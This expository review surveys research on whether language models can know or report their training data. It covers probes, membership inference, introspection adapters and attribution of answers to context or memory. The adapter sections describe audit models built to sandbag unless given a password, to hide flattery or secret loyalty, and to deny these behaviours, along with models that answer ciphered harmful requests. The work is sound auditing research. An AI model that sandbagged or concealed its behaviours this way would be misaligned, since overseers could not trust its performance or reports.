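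Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on, and because OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that this failure to reverse facts persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order.

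Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what a model needs to answer in reverse by comparing ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in. On invented celebrities, accuracy was again near zero with ordinary training, but reached 86.4% and 45.0% with the two fill-in methods. The researchers then repeated the fill-in training without ever hiding the item that came first in the fact, so the model never had to predict it. Accuracy fell to 0% for both methods.

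Even the successful models seemed to have learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than as a single representation that worked in both directions. Their internal activations for the two were far apart. For one of the methods, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts.

None of these experiments used real documents and their titles, so applying the results to sources is an inference. They suggest that a model learns to name the source of a passage mainly from texts in which the source follows the passage and counts towards the loss. Books of quotations, for example, put the author's name after the quotation, and critics often quote a line before saying where it is from. This is probably why chatbots can identify famous lines from *Hamlet*. But a model would have learned where those lines come from even if the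 developer had left the play itself out of the training data. Nobody writes such texts about an ordinary blog post.

### Training text that keeps its address

Some developers have started to restore web addresses to training documents, mainly because this makes training more efficient. Gao and colleagues placed the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The last stage is necessary because a model trained only on documents with addresses performs poorly without them. Such a model scored 28.8 on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7 for the ordinary model.

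*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar gain from full web addresses, where training on 60 billion tokens with them matched training on 100 billion without them. But Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages and found that such labels helped only when the later prompt was long enough for the model to work out the missing context. At least one released model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was trained with the type, language, domain and source before each text.

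These models come closer to having a source for each text. However, Gao and colleagues exclude the address from the loss, because including it slightly reduced performance. The model can therefore use the address to predict the document, but it is not trained to predict the address. StepFun did count its labels in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens. Because the labels came before the text, this could teach the model which sources are common but not which source belongs to which text. Given what Coda-Forno and colleagues found, neither method is likely to produce a model that can read a passage and name its address.

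Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with hashes, meaningless strings computed from them, and concluded that addresses mainly show which documents belong together. The model can benefit from this grouping without learning a source name that a person would recognise.

Such a model does learn how text from a given address tends to read. Gao and colleagues' model produced toxic text several times less often when the prompt began with en.wikipedia.org. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. However, factquizmaster.com, an address the researchers made up, also improved the scores. If a model responds appropriately to a website's name, that is therefore poor evidence that the website was in its training data.

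The obvious alternative is to put the address after the document and count it in the loss, so that the model learns to go from text to source. Fan and colleagues tried both positions with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| No address | 46.7 |
| Address before the text, excluded from the loss | 47.7 |
| Address after the text, included in the loss | 46.8 |

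Developers who care only about test scores have good reason to put the address first rather than last. These scores also don't measure whether the second model could name the right address. Other researchers have added document identifiers so that a model can cite its sources, rather than to make training faster.

### Later texts leave stronger traces

Training leaves other traces of a text even though the name of its source is usually lost. One of these traces depends on when the text appeared in training. The model typically assigns a text a much higher probability just after training on it, and this effect fades as later batches change the weights.

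Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped and reused but still faintly shows the older writing. They used Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have published the order of the training data. For up to a million sequences of 64 tokens per model family, they checked whether the model gave higher probability to sequences from later in training.

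The correlation between a sequence's position and its probability was positive but small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of this size is easy to detect in a large sample. With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. But it is little help in judging any single text. Even with a correlation of 0.1, someone who used the probabilities to guess which of two texts came later would be right only about 53% of the time.

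The fading is also incomplete. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of its first pass through the data. In another case, the developer's documentation listed a deduplicated dataset for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates. The odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The weights therefore contained better information about the training data than the documentation did, but extracting it required the exact order of both datasets and a statistical test on a very large number of sequences.

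### Training order in a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, used probes to look for signs of when a model had learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented alias, usually a random string of letters, so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one group after another. Then they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such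 as what it meant, and recorded the model's activations.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted them in two dimensions, the six averages lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. In a version with more natural aliases and more varied sentences, accuracy was about 80%. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish, especially early ones.

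The controls make an accidental result unlikely. Probe accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start and when it had trained on none of them. The researchers also matched the groups on 13 measurements of the model's activations and confidence, and most of the signal remained. They found the same effect in Qwen models and in a larger Llama model.

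It is less certain what the signal represents, but it seems to reflect some mixture of how recently and how much the model trained on a person. When the researchers trained the model on an early group again, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line, which suggests that the signal records the last exposure. But training on one group for three times as long also moved that group's average in the same direction. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, when every group was equally recent, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

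Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to what an author or website owner wants to know. The researchers put every person in both training stages but used different questions in each, so a probe had to identify which stage a particular question had appeared in. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The model had a fairly lasting trace of when it learned about a person, but only a weak, temporary trace of the individual training text.

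These results all come from fine-tuning on artificial data in separate blocks. In pretraining, developers normally shuffle the documents, so texts from one website do not arrive together, and even knowing exactly when the model trained on the blogger's review would not identify the website or the blogger.

### Probes for membership

A more direct approach is to train a probe to separate members from non-members. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with two released models in *From Representation to Readout*. They report the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

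| Model and texts | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Wikipedia text from pretraining | 0.78 |
| Tulu 3, WildChat conversations from post-training | 0.61 |
| Tulu 3, Aya instructions from post-training | 0.55 |

The apparently strong result for Wikipedia comes from comparing members dated before a cutoff with non-members dated after it. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising newer subjects, even if training had left no trace of any particular article. Dai and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies and simple text features, and the probe did much better. But a language model can recognise recent events from context that word counts miss, so the comparison only partly rules out this explanation.

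Another result in the paper also suggests caution. On the same Wikipedia texts, a score based on the probability the model assigned to each text had an AUC of 0.506, barely better than guessing. Either the probe detected information about membership in the training data that the probabilities did not reflect, or it mostly detected the texts' dates.

The researchers also ran a test in which the date could not help the probe. They divided a set of mathematics problems at random, fine-tuned a model on one part, and trained probes on its activations. The AUC was between 0.30 and 0.55, depending on the layer, with no clear improvement on the range before fine-tuning. A simple test based on the loss reached 0.61. Each sample had only 64 problems, and the researchers concluded that a yes-or-no probe was probably not sensitive enough at that size. Still, the probe failed where membership was most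 certain. The figures of 0.55 and 0.61 for post-training data are probably a better guide than 0.78 to what a probe can read about a single text, and even they could partly reflect how the developers selected the examples.

### Information that the output does not express

Dai and colleagues then changed the question. Instead of predicting membership, they measured how well the activations at each layer predict the correct next token of a text, and whether the model's own output makes use of that information. They compare three predictions. The first uses only the overall frequency of each token, the second comes from a probe trained on the activations, and the third comes from feeding the same activations directly into the model's own output layer. With L for the average loss of each prediction, the measures at a given layer are:

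- decodable information: D = L_frequency − L_probe
- used information: U = L_frequency − L_output
- the gap between them: G = D − U = L_output − L_probe

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1% based on frequency alone, 20% according to the probe and 5% according to the model's output layer. The losses are then about 4.6, 1.6 and 3.0, so D is 3.0, U is 1.6 and G is 1.4. The activations at that layer contain information about the token that is not yet reflected in the output. In the model the researchers tested, D was already positive in the early layers, while U started below zero and rose later. The early gap is partly due to the output layer being designed to read the last layer, so changes in the gap are more informative than its size.

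To isolate the effect of training on members, the researchers subtracted the average change for non-members from the average change for members. Ordinary fine-tuning increased both decodable and used information more for members, and the difference grew with repeated passes through the data. The researchers also tested a method meant to expose members by rewarding the model for reconstructing candidate texts. It reduced used information overall, but less for members, while decodable information changed about equally in both groups. Two models can therefore contain similar amounts of information about a training text but express it to different degrees.

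Another experiment shows how much the trace depends on what training made the model predict. The researchers included 64 mathematics problems in reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer and its format. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the full solutions, with the same number of exposures. After two passes, a test based on the loss of the written solutions identified the fine-tuned problems with an AUC of 0.91, but for the reinforcement learning problems the AUC stayed at 0.49, about chance. Reinforcement learning had still affected the model, because its accuracy on those problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on similar problems outside the training set fell from 13.2% to 8.8%.

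### What a probe can read and what a model can state

Used information, in Dai and colleagues' sense, shows that the model's output predicts the next words of a text. Answering a question about that text's role in training is a different task. To inform the answer, the trace of the blogger's review would also have to affect the probability of "yes" and "no" in a conversation about training data.

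Probes avoid this step because researchers supply the missing connection. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify who wrote each of 2,157 Guardian articles from a model's activations, and in the later layers the probes reached 100% accuracy. There were only 13 writers, and the probes had trained on labelled articles by each of them. The activations evidently distinguished the writers' styles, but the names came from the labels, so the result does not show that the model associated any of those styles with a name. A membership probe likewise relies on examples that researchers have already labelled as members or non-members.

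Further training can sometimes provide the same connection inside the model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model they had already fine-tuned in two stages to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On aliases left out of this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The computation that produces the model's answers could therefore use this information. But to teach the model to report the stage, the researchers had to know the correct one for thousands of aliases. They leave open whether a model can ever use this information without such training.

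## Whether a model can report what it was fine-tuned on

Some fine-tuned models can describe what they learned in training without extra training in how to report it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Researchers in such experiments can check the answers because they choose the training data.

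### Self-description without special training

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tasks using adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, called LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter adds 8,192 numbers to the existing 16.8 million.

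The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. In the last two tasks, the model had learned to get a user to say a target word without saying it itself.

| Behaviour in training | Example of a later question | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% | 82% |
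| Making the user say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | The same | 56% | 68% |

The questions help the model a lot. Several offer only two options, so a guess would often be right. One states that researchers have fine-tuned the model to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, so the model only has to say which way. The single-layer scores also come from whichever layer worked best for each task.

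Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and got about the same share of correct self-descriptions. A constant push towards risk seems to make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. That answer depends on the training, since a model trained to play safe would presumably answer differently, but it requires no memory of the training examples.

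Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour while making the model less able to report it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. After training, the model left out all five in about 90% of new dishes, up from 4%. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, compared with 0.48 before training. A version trained with rewards named an average of 0.07.

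The training seems to have made the words less likely in any context. Asked what a professional chef would use, the model included at least one of the five ingredients in 36% of its answers, down from 93%. To report the rule, it would have to produce the words it had learned to avoid. Mixing in 20 examples that named all five ingredients did not help. The model was still much better at giving an instance of its behaviour than at stating the rule. The ingredients it said it would personally use matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall.

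Larger models may do better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family on preferences randomly generated for 100 characters. Only the model with 32 billion parameters learned to report those preferences accurately, and only late in training. By then its reports had reached a faithfulness score of 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. The random preferences are an important control, since all but the smallest models had described their choices better than chance before this training, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

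### Training an adapter to answer the question

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked "What topic were you trained on?", which is much closer to what people ask chatbots. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer this question.

The researchers first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with its own topic. For each version, another language model wrote the example replies while playing a fan of the topic. The topic came up only if the user's message began with a secret code. For instance, one version answered the question "Are LLMs smart?" by comparing language models to basketball stars if the message began with the right code, but answered like any other assistant if the code was wrong or missing.

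The researchers then trained a single rank-16 adapter, A, on 4,660 of these models. At each step, they attached A to a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, asked the question qᵢ, and adjusted A to make the known answer yᵢ more probable. The loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where n is the number of examples, t counts the tokens of the answer, and P is the probability under Mᵢ with A attached. This is the usual next-token loss, but only A changes. Since the question and the adapter are the same for every model, only the fine-tuned weights can make the answer "basketball" for one model and something else for another.

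The researchers then attached the adapter to the 100 remaining models, whose topics it had not been trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For comparison, another language model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies. One method used replies to the direct question, and the other used replies to 20 chat questions. The researchers also tried hiding the topic behind an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in the adapter's training.

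| Trigger that hides the topic | Direct question | Twenty questions | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number code at the start | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

These figures are for a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. Asking the model directly was almost useless, even though its weights contained enough information for a nearly perfect answer. A user who gets a wrong or empty answer from a chatbot therefore can't conclude that its weights contain no trace of the training.

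The other task in the paper was to recover a news headline. Goel and colleagues took 8,860 headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. For each headline, a language model wrote 100 different stories about the event, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them. They then trained a new adapter on all but 100 of these models. With the adapter, answers to the question "What news headline have you been trained on?" scored 4.22 on average, compared with 1.00 without it. But the researchers had taken care to keep the headline out of the stories, so the right answer was a sentence that the model had never trained on, and the adapter had learned to summarise what the stories had in common.

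Neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as when the model was asked directly without an adapter. Another model first converted the answers into the right form, so a difference in format does not explain this. Goel and colleagues attribute it to the small, uniform training sets.

The researchers also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that triggered each topic. It was wrong for all 100 test models, and the same happened with each of the five base models they tried. Guessing would have been right about once in a thousand attempts. They suggest that a model can reveal a topic by activating a version of the behaviour, but to reveal a code it would have to work backwards from whatever detects the code.

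### Adapters for behaviours they were not trained on

An adapter that works only on models like those in its training set is of limited use to an auditor. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the method more general by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and more varied behaviours. For example, some of their models gave harmful advice in a particular role, and others failed tests on purpose unless the user supplied a password. After the usual training, they added a stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

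Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, all trained to deny them. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the best earlier tool. The improvement is modest, and allowing ten guesses makes a correct one more likely. But the adapter had not been trained on these behaviours, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

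The share of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports. The adapter tends to report one of the behaviours it learned to describe even when it is attached to a model that has none of them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its replies for two models that did deliberately underperform, and in 15.8% of its replies for models with other hidden behaviours. One such reply should therefore raise even odds of deliberate underperformance to only about two to one.

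Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, then tested the released method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French. At least 99% of the replies for that second model described a behaviour it didn't have. Retraining the phrase-inserting model with different adapter settings reduced the success rate from nearly perfect to almost zero. An auditor who didn't already know the trained behaviour couldn't tell whether the adapter had succeeded or failed.

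Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, and train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. This raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and reduced the share of replies describing invented behaviours from 59% to 29%. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

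One of their experiments separates training on a text from learning a behaviour. They took five checkpoints of the model that learned to switch to French and trained an adapter for each. After 100 of the 160 training steps, the model had trained on much of the data but had not yet learned the behaviour well, and the adapter succeeded on at most 8% of questions. By step 120, the model switched reliably and the success rate was above 50%. There was almost nothing to report until the model's behaviour changed.

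### Unplanned changes and unfamiliar models

In all these studies, researchers had implanted the behaviour on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) instead studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for their own purposes, and measured how each responded to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The adapter had to report whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

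They compared a standard adapter with one of their own design, which receives the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. They also trained a probe on the model's activations. The table shows accuracy for models based on Qwen3-14B that were not used in training.

| Method | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
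| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

The models' own answers were worse than random, which suggests that they mostly gave a stock reply. The new adapter was eight points better than always giving the most common answer, but for models based on Gemma 3 its lead in new categories was less than one point. The probe came close to the adapters in several comparisons and beat them when the models were familiar but the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that classification alone does not show a clear practical advantage for the adapters, though the adapters, unlike a probe, can also write a description.

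In November, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, identified one reason why adapters fail on unfamiliar models. With a training set of 520 fine-tuned models, the adapter had seen each about 18 times after 300 steps and had memorised them. Its results on AuditBench then stopped improving. To give it more variety, the researchers averaged the weights of pairs of models,

θ_new = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

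with λ between 0 and 1, and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours of the combined model. The share of correct replies on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%. (These are single replies from a 14-billion-parameter model, so they are not comparable with the 59% for an agent with ten guesses.) On the hardest group of models, the gain was only 0.36 points.

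Averaging cannot add behaviours that are missing from the training set. Each adapter also works only with versions of one base model. Boëlle and colleagues expect difficulty with larger changes in training method, such as a switch from example-based fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

### Introspection or a decoder of weight changes

An adapter's answer depends on how fine-tuning changed the weights, so the adapter does more than repeat a script or a system prompt. But it might have learned to translate weight changes into descriptions, much as a radiologist learns to read scans, rather than using an ability the model already had.

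The best evidence that fine-tuned models already have this ability is how little the adapter needs to add. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full one, and that adding one fixed vector to a layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Because that vector is the same for every model, it can't contain the answer for any of them, so the fine-tuned model must already have represented its behaviour in a form close to words. They do not claim, however, that their adapters achieve introspection in the strict sense.

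The failures look more like those of a decoder than those of a general ability to report one's training. Such an ability should have carried over from topics to headlines and persisted when Kutsyk and Zieliński changed the fine-tuning settings. The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its own training set, which suggests that it partly matches weight changes to a list of familiar descriptions.

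Outside programs can read the same information. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, trained networks that take an adapter's weights as input and predict properties of the data behind it, including which data the fine-tuning used. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, did similar work without running the base model. *LoRAcles* describes a separate language model that reads a fine-tune's weights and answers questions about them in ordinary language. This model did better on AuditBench than any earlier method. If a separate model can do this at least as well as the fine-tuned model itself, a good answer from the fine-tuned model is not evidence that it has privileged access to what it was trained on.

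*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that introspection requires a representation of an internal state, in addition to an output that depends on that state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold, and it would be accurate without any self-monitoring. On this view, an adapter's accuracy cannot settle whether the model introspects, and researchers would also need evidence about how the model computes its answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports produced models whose reports bypassed the internal signal they were supposed to describe. Intervening on the signal during training reduced the problem.

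An adapter also changes the model it is meant to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour behaved differently afterwards, so part of their apparent self-knowledge came from this change in behaviour. Goel and colleagues warn that their adapter could interfere with the fine-tuning it describes.

I think "decoder" is the wrong word only when nobody trained the model to translate anything, as with the risk-loving model.

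### From a fine-tune to a book in pretraining

It is much harder for a chatbot to tell an author whether *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* was in its pretraining data than to report what it was fine-tuned on. The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights contains only the effect of the fine-tuning. For a book in pretraining, the corresponding difference is between the finished model and the same model trained without the book. No developer makes that second model, so the difference can't be calculated.

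The book also has a far smaller effect. In the headline task, every training example was about the same event, so the updates reinforced each other. A book of 120,000 tokens makes up only three of every hundred million tokens in a four-trillion-token training run. Later training and other texts about the Belgica blur its effect further.

An adapter would also need labelled examples. Goel and colleagues could make thousands of fine-tuned models because each took little compute. Doing the same for pretraining would require thousands of full training runs, with known differences in the books they included. Banaei and Shahzad's re-run of one stage provides thousands of labelled documents but only one labelled model.

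Researchers could train an adapter on that one model by asking "Was this text in your training data?" about thousands of texts with known answers. But the question would differ between examples, so the adapter could learn to rely on the texts instead of the weights. It might learn, for instance, that famous books are usually in the training data and recent ones are not. Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an experiment where models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. The topic task excludes this shortcut because every model gets the same question.

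The successful reports also describe subjects and behaviour rather than sources. A grader who compares topics would give a high score to "a polar expedition", but that answer doesn't distinguish *Madhouse* from the crew's memoirs. What adapters fail to report is often something the fine-tuned model never learned to produce. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often revealed that the models complied with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in the users' messages. Similarly, the title or web address of a pretraining document is often something the model never learned to produce, or is missing from the text altogether.

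Two results come somewhat closer to pretraining. In the first, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on base models that already had a hidden behaviour, so the behaviour was not part of the difference the adapters learned to describe. The rate of correct reports was 8% to 10%, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added afterwards and 0% without an adapter. However, the behaviour still came from a concentrated round of fine-tuning. The second result came from an ordinary base model, where many of the adapter's reports were false.

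The other result is from *LoRAcles*, which fine-tuned models on small sets of actual pretraining documents and trained the reader to answer questions about them. It used up to 100,000 such fine-tunes. The reader's answers still include made-up claims and identify only the most prominent changes. In one example from the training data, the question is what the model "was trained to know or do", and the reference answer begins with practical advice on managing asthma. That answer describes what the documents were about, even though the researchers knew exactly which documents they had used.

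## Whether a model can say where an answer came from

Someone who asks a chatbot "Where did you get that?" may be asking about the conversation or about the training data. Suppose a user pastes in an article about the Belgica and asks how many of the crew died. The chatbot may take its answer from the article or from its training, and a user who wants to rely on the article needs to know which. If the answer came from training, the user may also want to know which text it learned this from. These are very different tasks for a model, because the article is part of the text it is processing, whereas the training texts left only changes in its weights.

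### The document or the model's memory

In *Context or Knowledge* (October 2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues studied how models answer the question about the conversation. They used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a pool of 155 simple facts, such as capitals and authors. The model received a one-sentence document and a question, answered it, and then had to report whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge"). Its instructions were to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were:

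| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Anyone who read the conversation could produce the same labels by checking whether the document gives the answer. The model might do this too, or it might check whether the answer matches something it learned in training. It might also use a trace of how it computed the answer.

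Such a trace could be in the model's key-value cache. As a model processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model reaches a later token, it uses the earlier keys to determine how relevant each earlier token is, and draws on the corresponding values. The software stores these numbers in the cache to avoid recomputing them. They depend on both the token and the text before it, so the word "France" in the question gets different numbers after a sentence about Tokyo than after one about snow. These numbers can therefore carry information about the document even if someone later deletes the document.

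The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. First they deleted the entries for the document or replaced them with entries for a different one. No report changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document. A model that had answered "Tokyo" from the document still reported "context" after the sentence about Tokyo was removed, and a model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported "knowledge" when the replacement document gave Paris as the capital.

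They then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. This time they left the document's entries alone and replaced the entries for the question and answer with those from the other run. Every report changed to match the run the new entries came from, while entries from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. With real Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the run the new entries came from. Since neither the document nor the wording of the answer had changed, the reports must have depended on something the model computed while answering.

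In the two smaller models, the researchers also changed this trace directly. They calculated the average difference *d* between the stored values in runs where the document supported the answer and runs where it was irrelevant. They then replaced the values *V* for the question and answer with

V′ = V ± αd,

where α sets the strength of the change. At α = 3, this reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

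When the researchers made the same kind of change while the model was still answering, it could also affect the answer itself. When the instructions favoured the document but the change favoured memory, the answer switched from the document's version to the remembered one in 71% of cases for the OLMo model and 51% for the Qwen model. The reports therefore draw on a state that also helps determine where an answer comes from, which is the best reason to take them seriously.

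However, Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are generally accurate. They kept only runs in which the unedited model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. These made up at least 92% of runs in most conditions, but only 81% to 82% for the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant documents. Because of this selection, the perfect scores show what the reports depend on but don't measure how often they are right. The conversations were also very short, and the researchers always asked about the source in the same words, right after the answer.

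The correct report for the first row of the table is also unclear. The researchers had checked that the model could name the capital without help, so it would presumably have answered "Paris" whatever the document contained. The trace may record that the document included the answer rather than that the model used it, and the experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

Chatbots that search the web have the same problem. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that if a retrieved page was also in the training data, the model can rely entirely on memory and still produce text that agrees with the page. They compared models' activations with and without the page, and used the difference to predict whether the page had been in the pretraining data, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models. But the Wikipedia texts in the pretraining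 data were older than the ones outside it, so the dates may explain some of this result, as with Dai and colleagues' probe. The method also failed on another benchmark. Even a correct prediction would show only that the model could have answered from memory.

### The user's words or the model's own

In a long conversation, a model can also confuse its own earlier statements with the user's. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test for this from psychology, where "reality monitoring" means distinguishing what one perceived from what one imagined. They gave six models from the Gemma and Llama families a series of word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words and the model copied the second, while in others the model invented the second word. The model then had to say whether a word had come from the user or from itself.

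When asked immediately, every model correctly identified all of its own words. When the models first worked through a block of pairs without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They attributed the rest of their own words to the user, so much of their apparent success with the user's words came from a general tendency to answer "the user". One version of Gemma got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions.

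With feedback after each answer, the models' accuracy rose to 57% for their own words but fell to 57% for the user's. One Gemma model began to reverse its answers systematically. After the delay, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These are fairly small or old models, and newer ones may do better. But the task was easy in principle, because the conversation showed who had supplied each word. The trace that Afendulev and colleagues found straight after an answer may be much harder for a model to use twenty questions later. A chatbot asked about its training data might guess early in a conversation that it trained on a certain book, and later treat the guess as something the user told it.

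### References produced from memory

Naming the training text an answer came from is harder because ordinary pretraining mostly leaves out source labels. Chatbots still give references when asked, and a model that has learned which titles, names and journals tend to go together can produce a convincing reference to a work that does not exist.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models working from memory and looked them up in three scholarly databases. The share of references without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 by a strict standard, and from 9.3% to 23.8% by a looser one. The looser figures are probably closer to the truth, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that met only the looser standard, 71 were real.

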